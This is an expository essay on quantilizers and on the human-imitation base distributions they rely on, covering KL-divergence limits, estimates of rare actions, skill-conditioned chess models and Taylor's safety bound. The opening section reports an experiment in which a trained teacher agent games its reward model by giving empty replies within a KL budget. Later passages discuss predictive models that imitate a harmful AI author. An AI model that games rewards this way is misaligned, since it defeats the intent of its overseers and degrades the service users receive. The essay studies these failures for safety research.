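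Cohen and colleagues limited the teacher's KL divergence from the base model over the whole conversation to 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others. Ten nats is about 14.4 bits, roughly the surprisal of six phone calls in the clinic's plan. Training could spread this divergence across the conversation or concentrate it at any point.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student also went silent, and the scoring model gave each empty reply a neutral reward of 0.5, so silence quickly earned a long series of these rewards. It used most of the budget in the first few turns. After several empty lines, the base model assigned a high probability to more of them, so continuing used almost none of the budget. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which made room for more rewards.

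With 10 nats, it could not make every turn empty, but it used nearly the whole budget to move in that direction and partly succeeded. Cohen and colleagues ran the experiment three times with the larger budget and four times with the smaller, and discarded one of those four because the teacher had learned too little.

Training made the conversations worse. When the language model GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, it picked the untrained teacher over the 10-nat teacher in 84.7 per cent of comparisons and over the 20-nat teacher in 88.7 per cent. In longer conversations, where the same budget had to cover more tokens, empty turns stayed about as frequent with 10 nats and became more frequent with 20. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence rather than the divergence per token.

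Cohen and colleagues use a short calculation to argue that the base model overestimates the probability of silence. If an agent always behaves in a certain way, its KL divergence from the base model is at least the surprisal of that behaviour. Since e¹⁰ ≈ 22,026, an agent can stay within 10 nats only if the base model gives the behaviour a probability of at least 1 in 22,026. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real conversations would have a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in response to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the trained teacher is more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training data, though within 10 nats of the model that imitates that process.

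This is a judgement about real conversations rather than a count, and I would not rely on the exact number. The 10-nat teacher was silent only some of the time. An agent that falls into a pattern in half of its conversations can stay within 10 nats even if the base probability of the pattern is about 1 in 2 billion. The 20-nat teacher was silent more consistently, but 20 nats allows for behaviour as rare as 1 in 485 million, and it is harder to be confident that the true frequency is lower than that. Mixtral also learned from many kinds of documents, and a worksheet or a broken web page may well contain the word "Teacher" with nothing after it. The experiment does show convincingly that training can make a simple behaviour routine when the base model rarely produces it, with only a small divergence from that model.

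Cohen and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to expect overestimates, even from an extremely careful predictor. Such a predictor weighs many hypotheses about how the demonstrators behave, favouring those that are simple and fit the record. Suppose one hypothesis fits everything clinic managers have done so far. A second hypothesis agrees with it about every past case but adds a rule that managers cancel every appointment the first time all the computers fail. The record contains no evidence against this rule, because the computers have never all failed. If the rule takes 20 extra bits to write down, the predictor has to give the second hypothesis about a millionth as much weight as the first. When the computers do fail, it must therefore give mass cancellation a probability of roughly one in a million or more, even if no manager would ever do it. More complicated responses need longer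 rules, so they can get much lower probabilities. The proof is for an ideal predictor that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, which is impossible to run in practice. More data helps this predictor only very slowly, because there is always some simple event that has not happened yet. Cohen and colleagues suggest a predictor that asks for help in such cases.

The one-in-a-million probability in this example measures the uncertainty that the record leaves, not a frequency among managers. An agent seeking a high reward can still exploit it.

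### Checking a rare estimate

We can test an estimate by watching what people do, but rare actions require many observations. Suppose we make n independent observations and never see the action. If its true frequency is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5 per cent when p is about 3/n. We can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the frequency is below 3/n, but we can't conclude that it is zero.

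To show that managers merge their waiting lists less than once in 10,000 times, we would need to watch 30,000 of them face that decision and see none merge their lists. For a frequency of one in a million, we would need 3 million. To confirm Cohen and colleagues' judgement about silent teachers, we would need about 66,000 comparable conversations without a single case. Even if we saw 10 managers out of 100,000 merge their lists, the true frequency could reasonably be anywhere between about 1 in 21,000 and 1 in 5,400.

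In long trajectories, the same situation hardly ever comes up twice. No two managers reach step 20 after the same nineteen steps, and the position before move 37 occurred in only one game. We can still pool many different situations and check whether actions with an estimate near 1 in 10,000 occur about that often. AlphaGo's predictor would suit this test. If each of the million held-back positions contained 200 moves at 1 in 10,000, and the estimates were accurate, players would have chosen one of those moves about 20,000 times, which is enough for the test.

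However, pooling can hide errors that cancel out. The total would still be right if half of those moves really occurred once in 100,000 times and the other half 19 times in 100,000. The predictor could therefore underestimate every move that takes long calculation to find, and the pooled test would not detect it.

### Actions that nobody has recorded

An action can be new without being strange. Suppose we have a record of what 10,000 managers did at step 12. Of these, 9,500 chose one of a few common responses, 200 chose less common responses that at least one other manager also chose, and 300 each did something no other manager did. How likely is the next manager to do something that isn't in the record?

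I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, crediting the main idea to Alan Turing. *Good–Turing estimation* estimates the total probability of all unseen actions as the number of actions seen exactly once, divided by the number of observations. Here that is 300/10,000, or 3 per cent. The reasoning is that if we remove one manager at random from the record and treat that manager as the newcomer, their action is missing from the remaining record only if nobody else took it, which is true of 300 managers in 10,000.

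Each unseen action may still be very rare. If there are 3,000 of them and they share the 3 per cent equally, each has a probability of 1 in 100,000. We can't measure any one of those probabilities with 10,000 observations, but we can measure their total with a typical error of around 0.2 percentage points.

Over a whole plan, these small chances add up. If there is a 3 per cent chance of an unrecorded action at each of the clinic's fifty steps, 78 per cent of managers' ordinary plans include at least one, and a rule against unrecorded actions would reject all of those plans. The percentage depends on how finely we describe the actions, since two letters with different wording can count as one action or as two.

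Language has the same property, because people constantly write sentences that nobody has written before. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, measured how well language models estimate the probability of rare sequences. Nobody knows the true probabilities for real language, so they used an existing language model as an artificial language whose probabilities they could calculate exactly. They then trained new models on text it generated and compared the new models' estimates with the true values.

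The new models underestimated the probability of sequences from the artificial language, especially the rarer ones. Some underestimation on average is unavoidable, because any excess probability a model gives to some sequences leaves less for others. The models gave some of this excess to sequences that the researchers had deliberately garbled. More training data reduced the underestimation but did not remove it.

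Those models are old, and the sizes of their errors are weak evidence about current models. Scheibner and colleagues found that newer models can be well calibrated on average, but a large error on very rare sequences would barely change that average. If the pattern in the older models also holds for records of human actions, an imitation model will tend to underestimate how likely people are to do the unusual things they do, and overestimate how likely they are to do some things they never would.

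## Which human is being imitated, and how much does the model know about them?

So far the clinic's managers have all been alike, each taking the favourable option with probability 0.2 at every step. Real managers differ in skill, and a model that predicts what "a manager" would do has to average over them. A *population-average model* imitates a person drawn at random from all the demonstrators. Suppose the demonstrators belong to k groups, whose shares of the total are w₁, w₂ and so on. The probability of a trajectory x is then

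P(x) = w₁ × P₁(x) + w₂ × P₂(x) + … + w_k × P_k(x),

where P₁(x) is the probability that someone in the first group carries out x. Statisticians call such a weighted sum a *mixture*.

Suppose one manager in 10,000 is an expert who takes the favourable option with probability 0.9 at every step, while everyone else stays at 0.2. A randomly chosen manager then takes the favourable option at the first step with probability 0.9999 × 0.2 + 0.0001 × 0.9 = 0.20007, which is too close to 0.2 for anyone looking only at first steps to notice the experts.

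Experts make the whole plan far more probable. Without them, the probability of fifty favourable steps was about 10⁻³⁵. An expert takes all fifty with probability 0.9⁵⁰, or about 1 in 194. One manager in 10,000 is an expert, so the probability that a random manager carries out the plan is about 5 × 10⁻⁷, or 1 in 2 million. The other 9,999 managers contribute almost nothing to this probability.

### Paying for expertise once

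Drawing an expert from the population adds 13.3 bits of surprisal, because experts are 1 in 10,000. Each favourable step by an expert then adds only 0.15 bits, or 7.6 bits for all fifty. The total is 20.9 bits, compared with 116 bits when every manager was ordinary.

The 13.3 bits are counted only once because an expert at step 1 is still an expert at step 50. If a different random manager decided each step, the all-favourable plan would have a probability of 0.20007⁵⁰, which is still about 10⁻³⁵.

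More generally, P(x) is at least w_k × P_k(x) for every group k, because no term in the mixture can be negative. A trajectory's surprisal under the mixture can therefore exceed its surprisal within group k by at most log₂(1/w_k) bits, however long the trajectory is. This limit is 19.9 bits for a group that makes up one person in a million, but there is no limit for a way of working that no demonstrator has.

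The all-favourable plan now has a surprisal of 20.9 bits, lower than the average of 36 for an ordinary manager's plan. This is because it is an expert's most probable plan, while the probability for ordinary managers is spread over trillions of plans. Experts rarely manage all fifty favourable steps, though. A typical expert plan has 45 and a surprisal of 36.7 bits under the mixture, so a monitor that used only total surprisal could not distinguish it from an ordinary manager's plan. Under a model of ordinary managers alone, the same plan would have a surprisal of 106 bits and would stand out clearly.

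Whether a monitor rejects the expert's plan thus depends on whether the model has learned about experts, who are one person in 10,000. The usual test of a model's quality, its average surprisal, would hardly change if the model left them out. It would rise by only about 0.007 bits per plan, from 36.

### Recognising an expert from the steps so far

A model that predicts one step at a time can still reproduce the mixture if it uses the earlier steps. The odds that the manager is an expert start at 1 to 9,999. Each favourable step multiplies these odds by 4.5, because an expert takes it with probability 0.9 and an ordinary manager with probability 0.2. Each usual step divides them by 8, because an ordinary manager takes it with probability 0.8 and an expert with probability 0.1.

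| Favourable steps in a row | Probability that the manager is an expert | Probability that the next step is favourable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 | 0.20007 |
| 3 | 0.009 | 0.21 |
| 5 | 0.16 | 0.31 |
| 6 | 0.45 | 0.52 |
| 7 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.90 |

After seven favourable steps, the odds are about 3.7 to 1 in favour of an expert. Those seven steps account for 14 of the plan's 20.9 bits, and the other 43 steps add just under 7. The phone call at step 12 could therefore have a probability of 0.2 or 0.9, depending on what the manager did before it.

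The calculation assumes that a person took the earlier steps. If an agent optimizing for a short waiting list took them, the model would still treat them as evidence of an expert and rate more favourable steps as probable. The silent teacher in Cohen and colleagues' experiment benefited from a similar effect, since a few empty lines made the base model assign a higher probability to further empty lines.

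Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, found that a small language model trained only to predict the next character in records of chess games learns to estimate a player's skill. He trained it on 16 million Lichess games, written as strings of moves without the players' ratings. He then trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050. Between the 25th and 35th turns of a game, the probe was right 90.5 per cent of the time. A probe trained on a randomly initialized copy of the network was right 69.3 per cent of the time, so part of the information could easily be extracted from the moves without training the network.

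Karvonen also tested whether the estimate affects the model's moves. He found a direction in the activations that distinguishes strong players from weak ones, and shifted the activations along it while the model played the chess engine Stockfish at its lowest level. The model won 69.6 per cent of its games without this change, 72.3 per cent when shifted towards strong play, and 11.9 per cent when shifted towards weak play.

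The effect was much larger in games that began with 20 random moves. The model won 16.7 per cent of those games on its own and 43.2 per cent with the shift towards strong play. Karvonen tentatively suggests that random moves look like weak play, so the model predicts more weak moves. The clinic's model would make the same mistake if an expert took over a plan from somebody else. Ten usual steps at the start would divide the odds that the plan is an expert's by about a billion, and the model would then rate the expert's next ten favourable steps as extremely improbable.

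A model that receives only the present situation can't use information from earlier steps. *Otter* (2026) describes a chess model that also receives the last 20 moves, which raised its accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a version that received only the position. Adding clock information brought the total gain to 7.62 points. Earlier moves may help for reasons other than skill. Monroe and colleagues point out that they can also reveal a plan the player is carrying out.

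### Telling the model how good the player is

An *expert-conditioned model* receives input that states or implies that the person being imitated is highly skilled. In chess, a designer can supply this information as an Elo rating, a number calculated from a player's results. A lead of 200 points corresponds to winning roughly three games out of four.

The first Maia project trained nine separate models, each on players in a narrow rating range, together covering ratings from about 1100 to 1900. *Maia-2* (Tang, Jiao et al., 2024) replaced them with a single model that receives both players' ratings. It sorts ratings into categories and learns a list of numbers for each category. The network extracts features from the position, and the two players' lists then change how much attention each feature gets. The same network weights can therefore produce different predictions for a beginner and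 a master in the same position.

The table shows how often three of these models predicted the move that a player made, in per cent.

| Players' rating | Maia trained on 1100-rated players | Maia trained on 1900-rated players | Maia-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1600 | 51.5 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
| 1600 to 2000 | 49.1 | 52.3 | 54.2 |
| Over 2000 | 45.9 | 53.2 | 53.9 |

Maia-2 was right 53.25 per cent of the time on average across the three groups, about two percentage points more than the best older model. The first two columns better show the effect of imitating the wrong person, because their models differ only in whose games they learned from. For the strongest group of players, the model trained on 1100-rated players was right 7.3 percentage points less often than the one trained on 1900-rated players.

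A modest difference like that compounds over a game. On another test set, Tang and colleagues measured perplexity, the reciprocal of the typical probability a model gives to the move played. For players rated over 2000, it was 6.01 under the 1100 model and 4.86 under the 1900 model. At those averages, 40 moves by one strong player would be about 5,000 times as probable under the 1900 model as under the 1100 model.

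Tang and colleagues also examined how the probability of the correct move changes as they raise the rating. With the nine separate models, the probability rose with every increase in just 1 per cent of positions, compared with 27 per cent for Maia-2. The separate models might predict that players at one level find the right move, that players slightly above them blunder, and that the next group finds it again. Some of the remaining irregularity in Maia-2 may be real, and Tang and colleagues deliberately did not force the model to be consistent across ratings. Still, an estimate for a particular rating may partly reflect noise that varies between neighbouring ratings.

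Information that helps one prediction may be almost irrelevant to another. Changing the rating of the player to move altered Maia-2's first-ranked move in up to 22 per cent of positions, while changing the opponent's rating altered it in at most 6 per cent.

The weakest and strongest players are hard to imitate. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) used simpler models, based on short sequences of moves, for seven skill levels. Accuracy fell most for novices and experts, whose habits differ from those of intermediate players. Maia-2 groups everyone rated 2000 or above, from good club players to the best in the world, into one category. Its predictions for that category are therefore an average over a mixed group, dominated by whichever players contributed the most games. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the best players' moves are difficult to model because of their depth.

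Maia-3 treats ratings as a continuous scale. Monroe and colleagues had it learn one list of numbers for a rating of 0 and another for 5000, and it blends the two in proportion for any rating in between. At 1500, the blend is 70 per cent the list for 0 and 30 per cent the list for 5000. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) describes changing the rating as a walk along a straight line, since the input moves in one direction while the model's weights stay fixed.

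The strongest human players have ratings of around 3000, but the scale continues to 5000. If a user requests a rating of 4000, the model still returns a complete set of probabilities. It extrapolates them from human games, but no human has ever played at that level, so no human games can confirm them.

### What a weak rating changes inside the model

When Maia-2 gives a strong move a low probability at a rating of 1100, the network may have failed to detect what makes the move strong, or it may have detected this and still predicted that a weak player would miss it. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) tested these explanations on more than a million positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at low ratings and the best move at high ones.

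The researchers listed 172 chess concepts that a program can check on the board, such as a threat to a particular piece, and trained linear probes to detect each one from Maia-2's activations. The probes were right about 96 per cent of the time, and their accuracy hardly changed with the player's rating. A probe trained at one rating also worked well at the others. The network's activations encoded a threat even when the network predicted that the player would overlook it.

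Jiao and colleagues next tested whether this information was enough to choose a better move. They retrained only the last layer, which turns the activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2 per cent of the model's parameters. For ratings below 1200, the share of positions in which the model ranked the best move first rose from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. It reached 80.0 per cent even when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. In another experiment, they left the weights unchanged and amplified the internal features associated with the relevant concept, which raised the share to 42.7 per cent, compared with 16.3 per cent when they amplified random features.

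To check whether retraining the last layer had simply improved the model's chess in general, Jiao and colleagues applied layers trained for one concept to positions that depended on other concepts. At all but the lowest ratings, these layers did worse on average than the original model, which suggests that each had learned to use particular information that was already present.

This result is limited because Jiao and colleagues included only positions that Maia-2 gets right at a high rating, so its weights had to contain the necessary skill in some form. Their concepts also describe only the current board and leave out plans several moves long. The experiment doesn't cover moves that the network would miss at every rating, which may include Lee Sedol's move 78. In the positions they studied, the low probability Maia-2 gives the correct move at a weak rating is a prediction about weak players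 and a poor guide to what the network can work out.

### Asking a language model for an expert

A language model has no input for a manager's rating, but a prompt can describe the manager. A designer who wants a good base distribution might begin the document with a note that one of the country's best clinic managers wrote the plan below. The model then predicts how such a document continues.

The effect of such a note has a limit, which follows from the definition of conditional probability. If E is the event that the author fits the description, then

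P(x | E) = P(x and E) / P(E) ≤ P(x) / P(E).

If one author in 10,000 fits the description, conditioning on it can make a plan at most 10,000 times as probable. The probability of the all-favourable plan rises by nearly this much, from about 5 × 10⁻⁷ for a random manager to 0.005 for a known expert. A quantilizer with q = 1/10,000 has the same limit.

Carey made this comparison in a short forum post, where he suggested modelling language models as quantilizers whose q is the likelihood that a human would write the prompt. He concluded that any guarantee would be very weak because that likelihood is very low. For example, a 40-token prompt at 3 bits per token has a probability of about 10⁻³⁶, so the guarantee would only limit the increase to a factor of 10³⁶, which excludes practically nothing.

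Carey is right about the guarantee but probably overstates how much difference a prompt usually makes. Most of those 120 bits come from the choice of words, and a designer could have described the same manager in many other ways. If the wording gives the model no information about the plan except that an expert wrote it, it raises the plan's probability by a factor of at most 10,000, however improbable the exact words are. But nobody has shown what other information a particular prompt gives the model.

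The description may also be false. Suppose every expert is introduced as one of the best managers in the country, but so is 1 in 100 of the other managers. Then only about 1 per cent of the managers introduced this way are experts. The next step is favourable with probability 0.207, barely more than for a random manager, and the all-favourable plan has a probability of about 1 in 20,000. The introduction is slightly stronger evidence of expertise than three favourable steps. An example of expert work in the prompt could easily be stronger evidence than the praise.

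Praise can also mislead about character. A designer might ask for a plan by a capable and good manager, but people who think of themselves as good don't always behave well. A model that has learned from their writing should allow for the manager behaving badly.

Jiao and colleagues warn that asking a language model to act at a given skill level does not by itself show that its answers match that level. Checking the match requires an independent measure of proficiency. Chess ratings provide one, but clinic management has no measure as precise.

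### Requests that no human author fits

More ambitious requests can change which kind of author the model imitates. Suppose that, besides the experts, one plan in a million in the training data comes from an AI system that is far better at this task than any manager. Consider two requests, again with invented numbers:

| Request | Chance that an expert's plan meets it | Chance that the AI system's plan meets it | Odds, expert to AI system |
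|---|---|---|---|
| Shorten the list by a third | 1 in 2 | 1 | 50 to 1 |
| Eliminate the list within a week | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10 | 1 to 1,000 |

For the first request, a good predictor assigns a higher probability to a human author, because experts are a hundred times as common as the AI system. For the second, it assigns a higher probability to the AI system, even if both prompts say "expert manager", because the difficulty of satisfying the request outweighs the AI system's rarity.

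Evan Hubinger and colleagues developed this concern at length in 2023. If someone asks a predictive model for work beyond what any human could produce, an AI system may be the most plausible author, and that system could have harmful aims. The model need not have those aims itself to predict accurately what such a system would write.

A less sinister possibility is that the most plausible source of a plan that eliminates a waiting list in a week is a novel, a fraud or an advertisement. The model would still be imitating something in its training data, and its probabilities may be accurate. But they would no longer describe what a competent person would do in a clinic, which was the reason for using them as a base distribution.

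The objection is weaker against modest requests. A prompt for a manager in the top 10 per cent describes thousands of real people, and the training data may include many examples of their work. The problem starts when a request is harder for real experts to meet than for an impostor or an AI system, and the designer cannot tell from the prompt alone where that point is. With Maia-3, the designer can at least see that a rating of 4000 is higher than any human's.

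### When the model knows too much

More information about the person usually makes predictions more precise. Monroe and colleagues cite research that identified individual chess players from a few of their games, and other work that predicted a player's moves better after further training on that player's record. With enough information, a model might predict one particular manager almost perfectly. That would create a different problem for quantilizers, which would have hardly any alternatives to choose from.

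A reader commenting on *Alignment Newsletter #48* (Shah, 2019), which discussed research on quantilizers, asked where the base distribution would come from if a machine-learning model could predict people really well. Such a model would assign almost all the probability to one specific action. The reader argued that a less accurate model's remaining uncertainty would reflect the learning algorithm more than the human. People could deliberately choose at random to help the quantilizer, but the reader didn't see how they were supposed to do so.

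Suppose a predictor gives the standard letter at step 12 a probability of 0.9999 for one fully described manager. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 can raise the combined probability of all the alternatives at most tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001, so it sends the letter at least 99.9 per cent of the time. It can avoid the letter entirely only if q is 0.0001 or lower. It would then choose among actions this manager would almost certainly not take, and the differences between their probabilities might be little more than errors in the predictor.

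The second half of the reader's argument is too strong, because uncertainty can also come from what the designer leaves out of the description. Given only that somebody manages a clinic, a model should assign the phone call a probability of 0.2 if a fifth of managers would make it. A better learning algorithm would not change that figure, which is correct for managers as a group. But if a fifth of managers always phone and the rest never do, a full description of the manager would change the probability to 0 or 1.

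The person who replied to the comment admitted having no great solution but suggested creating variety deliberately, since people often fail to take an action only because it didn't occur to them. The designer could define a range of starting conditions and use the predictor to estimate what the human would do in each. For example, the options could appear in a different order, the room could be slightly warmer or colder, or the human could have just thought of some random words. An action's base probability would be the share of starting conditions that lead to it.

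Suppose a perfect predictor runs 1,000 such variations of step 12. The manager sends the standard letter in 780 of them, phones in 200 and merges the doctors' lists in 20. The base distribution is then 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, even though the predictor assigns probability 1 to the actual outcome in each variation.

The commenter also raised an objection to their own proposal. If the decision is whether to wear a jacket, changing the temperature changes which choice is right, so the base distribution would include some actions suited to a different temperature. The commenter expected the method to work in most cases but not in the worst ones. Another difficulty is that someone has to choose the variations. If half of them had the manager read an article about queues just beforehand, merging the lists might become ten times as probable. An action's improbability would then depend partly on what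 the designer thinks could easily have been different.

Another comment proposed dropping the human model and giving actions higher probability the less they would affect the agent's ability to achieve other goals. This avoids predicting people, but a low probability no longer means that people rarely take that action.

Current chess models are far from predicting human moves perfectly. Maia-3 gets more than two in five wrong, and Tang and colleagues note that the same player won't always make the same move in the same position. Any such randomness would remain even if the model had a complete record of the player's habits. It is unknown how much would remain if the model had a complete description of the player's state of mind.

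### The reference class problem

A person belongs to many groups at once, and the same action can have a different probability in each. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. The nineteenth-century logician John Venn gave the example of John Smith, an Englishman with tuberculosis who is considering a move to Madeira. Suppose living there harms nine in ten Englishmen but helps nine in ten people with tuberculosis. Both statistics are correct and both apply to Smith, but the first suggests the move would harm him and the second suggests it would help.

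The problem is easiest to see when probabilities are frequencies, because a frequency has to be counted within some group. The philosopher Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that other leading accounts of probability face versions of it too, and concluded that conditional probabilities ("the probability of this, given that") are the fundamental ones. On this view, the question of how probable it is that a human would carry out the clinic's plan is incomplete until we specify a group of humans and what information the model has about the one who is acting.

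The all-favourable plan has at least five defensible probabilities:

| What the model knows about the manager | Probability that the next step is favourable | Probability that all fifty steps are favourable |
|---|---|---|
| Not an expert | 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻³⁵ |
| Nothing | 0.20007 | 5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Introduced as one of the best | 0.207 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Took the first seven favourable steps | 0.75 | 0.0085 |
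| An expert | 0.9 | 0.005 |

The whole plan is more probable in the fourth row than in the fifth because seven of the fifty steps have already happened. Google's 1-in-10,000 figure for move 37 could belong in any of the first three rows of a similar table for Go, since Google did not specify which human it meant in the announcement.

One response is to use the narrowest group that fits, such as Englishmen with tuberculosis in Venn's example. Narrowing the group as far as possible leaves only one member, which brings back the perfect predictor. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended stopping at the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist.

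For rare actions, that rule stops quite early. Confirming that experts take an action less than once in 10,000 times would require 30,000 observations of experts. With one expert in every 10,000 managers, we would have to search through some 300 million managers to find that many. A record of ordinary size can support an estimate of how often managers in general take a rare action, or a rough estimate about experts, but an estimate of how often experts take a rare action has to come from the model's assumptions.

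## Which probabilities does a quantilizer's safety guarantee depend on?

The guarantee depends on q and on the base distribution's total expected cost, not on the probability of any single plan. It therefore holds even though every ordinary fifty-step plan is extremely rare.

Taylor's proof of the guarantee is short. For an action a, D(a) is the base probability, Q(a) is the quantilizer's probability, and c(a) is the cost.

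1. For every action, Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, which follows from how a quantilizer selects.
2. A cost is never negative, so c(a) × Q(a) ≤ c(a) × D(a)/q.
3. Adding this up over all actions, the expected cost under Q is at most 1/q times the expected cost under D.

In the clinic's first decision, suppose that striking patients off does 100 units of harm and the other four options do none. The base probability of striking them off is 0.01, so the base distribution's expected harm is 1. With q = 0.1, the quantilizer's expected harm can be at most 10. The quantilizer strikes patients off one time in ten, so its expected harm is exactly 10.

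If a catastrophe has a cost of 1 and every other outcome has a cost of 0, the bound limits the probability of the catastrophe. If the base distribution leads to the catastrophe with probability 10⁻⁶, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 leads to it with probability at most 10⁻⁴. This holds whether the 10⁻⁶ comes from a single plan or from a billion plans that contribute 10⁻¹⁵ each.

The utility function doesn't appear in the bound either, so the bound holds even if the utility function ranks the most harmful actions highest. A quantilizer reaches the bound only if all the harmful actions fall within the best fraction q. If they are spread evenly across the ranking, the quantilizer takes them as rarely as the human-imitation model does.

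The bound gives no information once the base probability of a harm is as large as q. If people cause some harm once in 50 times, then at q = 0.01 the bound is 0.02/0.01 = 2, though no probability can exceed 1. If a harm has a base probability of one in a million and a designer will accept at most a 1-in-1,000 chance of it, the guarantee is enough only if q is at least 0.001.

The limit also holds for the shortcut of drawing 1,000 plans and returning one of the best 100 at random. If harmful plans have base probability p, the draw contains 1,000p of them on average. Even if they all reach the top 100, the chance of returning one is at most 1,000p/100, or 10p, the same bound as for q = 0.1.

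### Why no other agent does better under the same limit

A designer who doesn't know the cost function can require the agent's expected cost to be at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. Taylor also proved that no agent that meets this requirement has a higher expected utility than the quantilizer.

To see why, suppose an agent took some action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. If that action were the only one with a cost, the agent would exceed the limit. An agent that is safe for every possible cost function must therefore keep every probability ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer gets the most utility within those caps by giving the best action as much probability as its cap allows, then the next best, and so on until the probabilities sum to 1.

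Carey concludes that an agent that maximizes a weighted sum of usefulness and similarity to humans may settle on one action and take it every time. If that action has a base probability of 1 in 10,000, the ratio of the agent's probability to the base probability is 10,000, even if the weights looked sensible. When actions vary continuously, any exact action has a base probability of zero, so there is no limit on how much harm always choosing it could do.

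### When hidden effects can be good

The proof needs costs that are never negative, but the things a utility function leaves out can also be good. Carey therefore split an action's true value into the utility the designer wrote down and a hidden part that can have either sign. He assumed that the hidden part averages at least −k when the demonstrators act. What the designer can guarantee then depends on how good or bad the hidden part can be:

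| Possible hidden effects | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| Never better than some ceiling, but possibly very harmful | Quantilization |
| Never worse than some floor, but possibly very good | Pure imitation or pure optimization |
| No limit in either direction | Pure imitation |

If the hidden part is at most C, its average under a quantilizer is at least −k/q − (1 − q)C/q. When C is zero, hidden effects can only be harmful, and this becomes Taylor's bound, −k/q.

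Suppose that sending reminders has a hidden benefit of 10, because some patients call back about worsening symptoms, and that striking patients off has a hidden harm of 500. Under the base distribution, reminders contribute 0.5 × 10 and striking off contributes −0.01 × 500, so the two cancel and k is zero. The quantilizer at q = 0.1 never sends reminders and strikes patients off one time in ten, for an average of −50. Carey's formula allows for −90. If both effects were 100 times larger, the base distribution would still average zero, but the quantilizer would average −5,000.

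We can restore the original bound by counting only the harms. Expected harm under the base distribution is 5, so at q = 0.1 the quantilizer's expected harm is at most 50. But the designer then has to know that people do little harm in total, which is a stronger requirement than knowing that they do well on balance.

That requirement may fail even for everyday behaviour. MIRI reports Taylor's finding that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility. For instance, moving an appointment by ten minutes could put a patient on the road at the moment of an accident or keep them away from one. People can't foresee such effects, so the good and bad ones roughly cancel. A system that could foresee them might select actions that cause the harms without the benefits that would offset them.

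Carey's experiments don't settle how much this matters in practice. Of his three tasks, only the pinball game had a ceiling on the hidden part, so the guarantee applied only there. Yet quantilization did best in the hopping task. He points out that his programs also differed from the theorem's quantilizer because they learned from a sample of demonstrations instead of the true base distribution, and the trained networks only approximated a quantilizer.

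### When the model is wrong about people

The safety guarantee depends on the model's probabilities, because the quantilizer samples from the model. Suppose people cause a certain harm with probability 10⁻⁸, but the model assigns it 10⁻⁴. At q = 0.01, the quantilizer may cause the harm with probability up to 10⁻². A designer who calculated the bound from human behavior alone would get 10⁻⁶.

Write M(a) for the model's probability of an action and H(a) for the probability that a person takes it. If the model overstates harmful actions by at most a factor r, then M(a) ≤ r × H(a) for each of them, and

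Q(a) ≤ M(a)/q ≤ (r/q) × H(a).

The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most r/q times the human's. In the example, r is 10,000 and q is 0.01, so the factor is a million. Only errors about harmful actions weaken the guarantee. If letters do no harm, a model can badly overstate how often managers send them without affecting the guarantee.

If the designer can recognise a harm, they can bound its probability without using r or observing people, by sampling plans from the model and checking for the harm. If none of 3 million sampled plans causes it, the 3/n rule gives 95 per cent confidence that its probability under the model is below one in a million, which limits its probability under the quantilizer at q = 0.01 to 1 in 10,000. However, a designer who can recognise a harm can also filter it out or add it to the utility function. For harms that nobody thought to look for, the designer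 still has to derive the bound from human behaviour using r.

An error in the other direction makes the quantilizer less useful. In the waiting-list example, 1 manager in 2,000 merged the doctors' lists, but the model estimated 1 in 10,000. With q = 0.01, a quantilizer based on the true frequency could merge the lists up to 5 per cent of the time, but one based on the model could do so at most 1 per cent of the time.

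The model's probabilities must add up to 1, so the 0.0004 missing from merging the lists goes to other actions. That underestimate is harmless only if those actions are harmless. If all of it goes to the standard letter, the letter's probability rises from 0.8 to 0.8004, which changes little. If it all goes to an action that wipes the appointment records, which people take once in a million times, the model overstates that action's probability by a factor of about 400. The bound at q = 0.01 then rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 4 in 100.

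### An imitator that errs on the low side

One remedy is a model that never overstates how likely people are to take an action, so that r is at most 1. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator designed for this purpose. The imitator maintains many hypotheses about the demonstrator and updates their weights as it observes the demonstrator's actions. At each step, it keeps the hypotheses with substantial weight and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator queries the demonstrator for an action.

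Suppose that three hypotheses about the clinic's manager are still plausible at step 12:

| Action | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B | Hypothesis C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send a letter | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phone | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Cancel every appointment | 0 | 0 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Ask the manager | – | – | – | 0.10 |

An equally weighted average of the three hypotheses would give mass cancellation a probability of about 0.03, which a quantilizer could multiply. The pessimistic imitator gives it zero because at least one plausible hypothesis does. If the correct hypothesis is among those the imitator keeps, the imitator never gives an action more than its true probability. A quantilizer that raises no action's probability above 1/q times the imitator's estimate therefore has an expected cost of at most 1/q times the human's.

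The imitator keeps each hypothesis whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that hypothesis and all more plausible ones, where α is a parameter. If α is a hundredth of the correct hypothesis's initial weight, the imitator keeps the correct hypothesis forever with a probability of at least 99 per cent. A smaller α is safer but makes the imitator query the human more often.

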